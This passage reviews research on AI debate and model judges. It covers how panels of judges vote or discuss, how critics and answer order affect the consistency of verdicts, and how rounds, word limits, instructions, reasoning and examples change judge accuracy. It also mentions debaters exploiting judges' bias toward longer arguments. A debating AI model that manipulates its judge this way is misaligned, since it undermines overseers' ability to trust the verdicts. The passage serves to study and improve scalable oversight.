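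Voting without discussion gave higher final accuracy than requiring judges to reach a consensus. Judges mostly conformed to the majority. When they had to reach a consensus, 54% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5% of those in the majority. Without this requirement, the figures were 25% and 8%.

Discussion worked better in panels of seven judges drawn at random from five different models, where it raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Minority judges in these panels adopted the right answer more often than they abandoned it (28% against 11%), while those in panels of seven identical judges abandoned it more often than they adopted it (17% against 9%).

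The mixed panels were already right 61.3% of the time before the debate, so the procedure raised their accuracy by only about three percentage points. Their members also had different demographic personas, so the benefit may not have come from mixing models. Panels of seven were not reliably better than panels of three. The researchers did not test voting in mixed panels.

A second model can also make a judge less consistent. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, had a judge compare two answers, then hear a critic who was encouraged to disagree. They repeated the process after changing something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers or the length of one of them. On one set of questions, DeepSeek-V3 gave the same verdict in both orders 82% of the time when judging alone and 72% after one exchange with a critic. This rate fell for every pairing of judge and critic,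 and further exchanges did not reliably restore it.

Ma and colleagues conclude that discussion among judges amplifies bias. But consistency fell for all four biases they tested, which might mean that discussion made verdicts less stable in general. They also measured whether verdicts changed but not whether the verdicts were right.

GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in both orders 79% of the time when it judged alone, but 65% of the time after three exchanges with another copy of itself. With a critic that the researchers had modified to remove its position bias, the figure was 83%. Letting a model read several independent verdicts before writing its own also avoided most of the loss in consistency.

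### Rounds, questions and word limits

To stop judges from deciding too early, Michael and colleagues suggest giving a bigger reward for being right and requiring another round after the first one and whenever the judge switches sides. Early stopping contributed to wrong verdicts in only 5% of their debates, so these changes could have raised accuracy by at most about five percentage points.

Neither QuALITY team has tested the effect of a minimum number of rounds by requiring it of only some judges. Comparing the two teams' experiments doesn't isolate that effect either, because they differed in too many other ways. None of the 16 judges who answered Khan and colleagues' survey said they usually decided after the first round.

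In Khan and colleagues' experiment, letting people comment after each round of a debate did not change their accuracy, compared with having them read the debate only at the end. This surprised the researchers, who had expected judges to steer the debate towards whatever puzzled them. Without questions from the judge, debaters might not know what the judge has misunderstood. Accuracy fell when GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions and model judges gave the verdicts.

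Limits on speech length keep debaters from exploiting judges' bias toward longer arguments, but could also make them leave out evidence. The need for limits is clearer with model judges than with human ones. In Khan and colleagues' survey, 56% of respondents found longer arguments easier to judge, and 38% saw no difference. The researchers then gave people debates with either 80 to 110 or 300 to 350 words per argument. Accuracy in debates stayed between 86% and 92% throughout this series of experiments, so length probably had no large effect. Each experiment used different questions, and the one on length had only 32, so it could have missed a smaller effect.

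### Instructions, examples and checklists

Telling a model judge to be careful can make it reject good arguments as well as bad ones. When Khan and colleagues explained their quotation labels more clearly, the judge followed the labels even when they were wrong. Laddha and colleagues told judges to be strict and found that accuracy could rise or fall. When Phi-4-mini, a small model, reasoned at length under this instruction, its accuracy fell from 88% to 76%, apparently because it began to doubt correct answers. Qwen3-4B, giving one-word verdicts, improved by about 1.5 points, and the best judges hardly changed.

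Asking judges for more reasoning has mixed effects. Laddha and colleagues tested 13 models with and without long reasoning. Eight judged mathematics better when they gave a one-word verdict, and eight judged general questions better after reasoning. On questions about what a pronoun refers to, reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71% to 95%. Developers would have to test whether asking for reasoning helps on the kind of question they want judged.

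Examples of past debates helped some model judges more than instructions did. Khan and colleagues added four finished debates with their correct answers to the prompt, which raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about six points but did not help GPT-3.5-Turbo. They also trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from the earlier human debates. Its accuracy improved when it was trained to give only the correct answer, but fell when it was trained to imitate the human judges' reasoning. Both methods need debates with known answers, so they may not transfer to questions whose answers nobody can check.

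A checklist for human judges could target the mistakes that the two QuALITY teams found. Before deciding, the judge might restate the question, identify each side's best evidence, and check whether the other side had answered it. A judge who did this in the "Jupiter's Joke" debate might have noticed that nobody had produced evidence of a ransom. No published study has tested such a checklist in AI debate. A fair test would give it to a random half of the judges and measure their confidence as well as their accuracy, since the extra effort might only make them more confident in a wrong answer.

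Yang and colleagues recommend several practices for experimenters, including reporting how often verdicts change when the answers swap places, how strongly the errors of different judges are correlated, and how the software handles a verdict it can't read. The last item is relevant to their own experiment, because their program counted unreadable first verdicts as votes for A.
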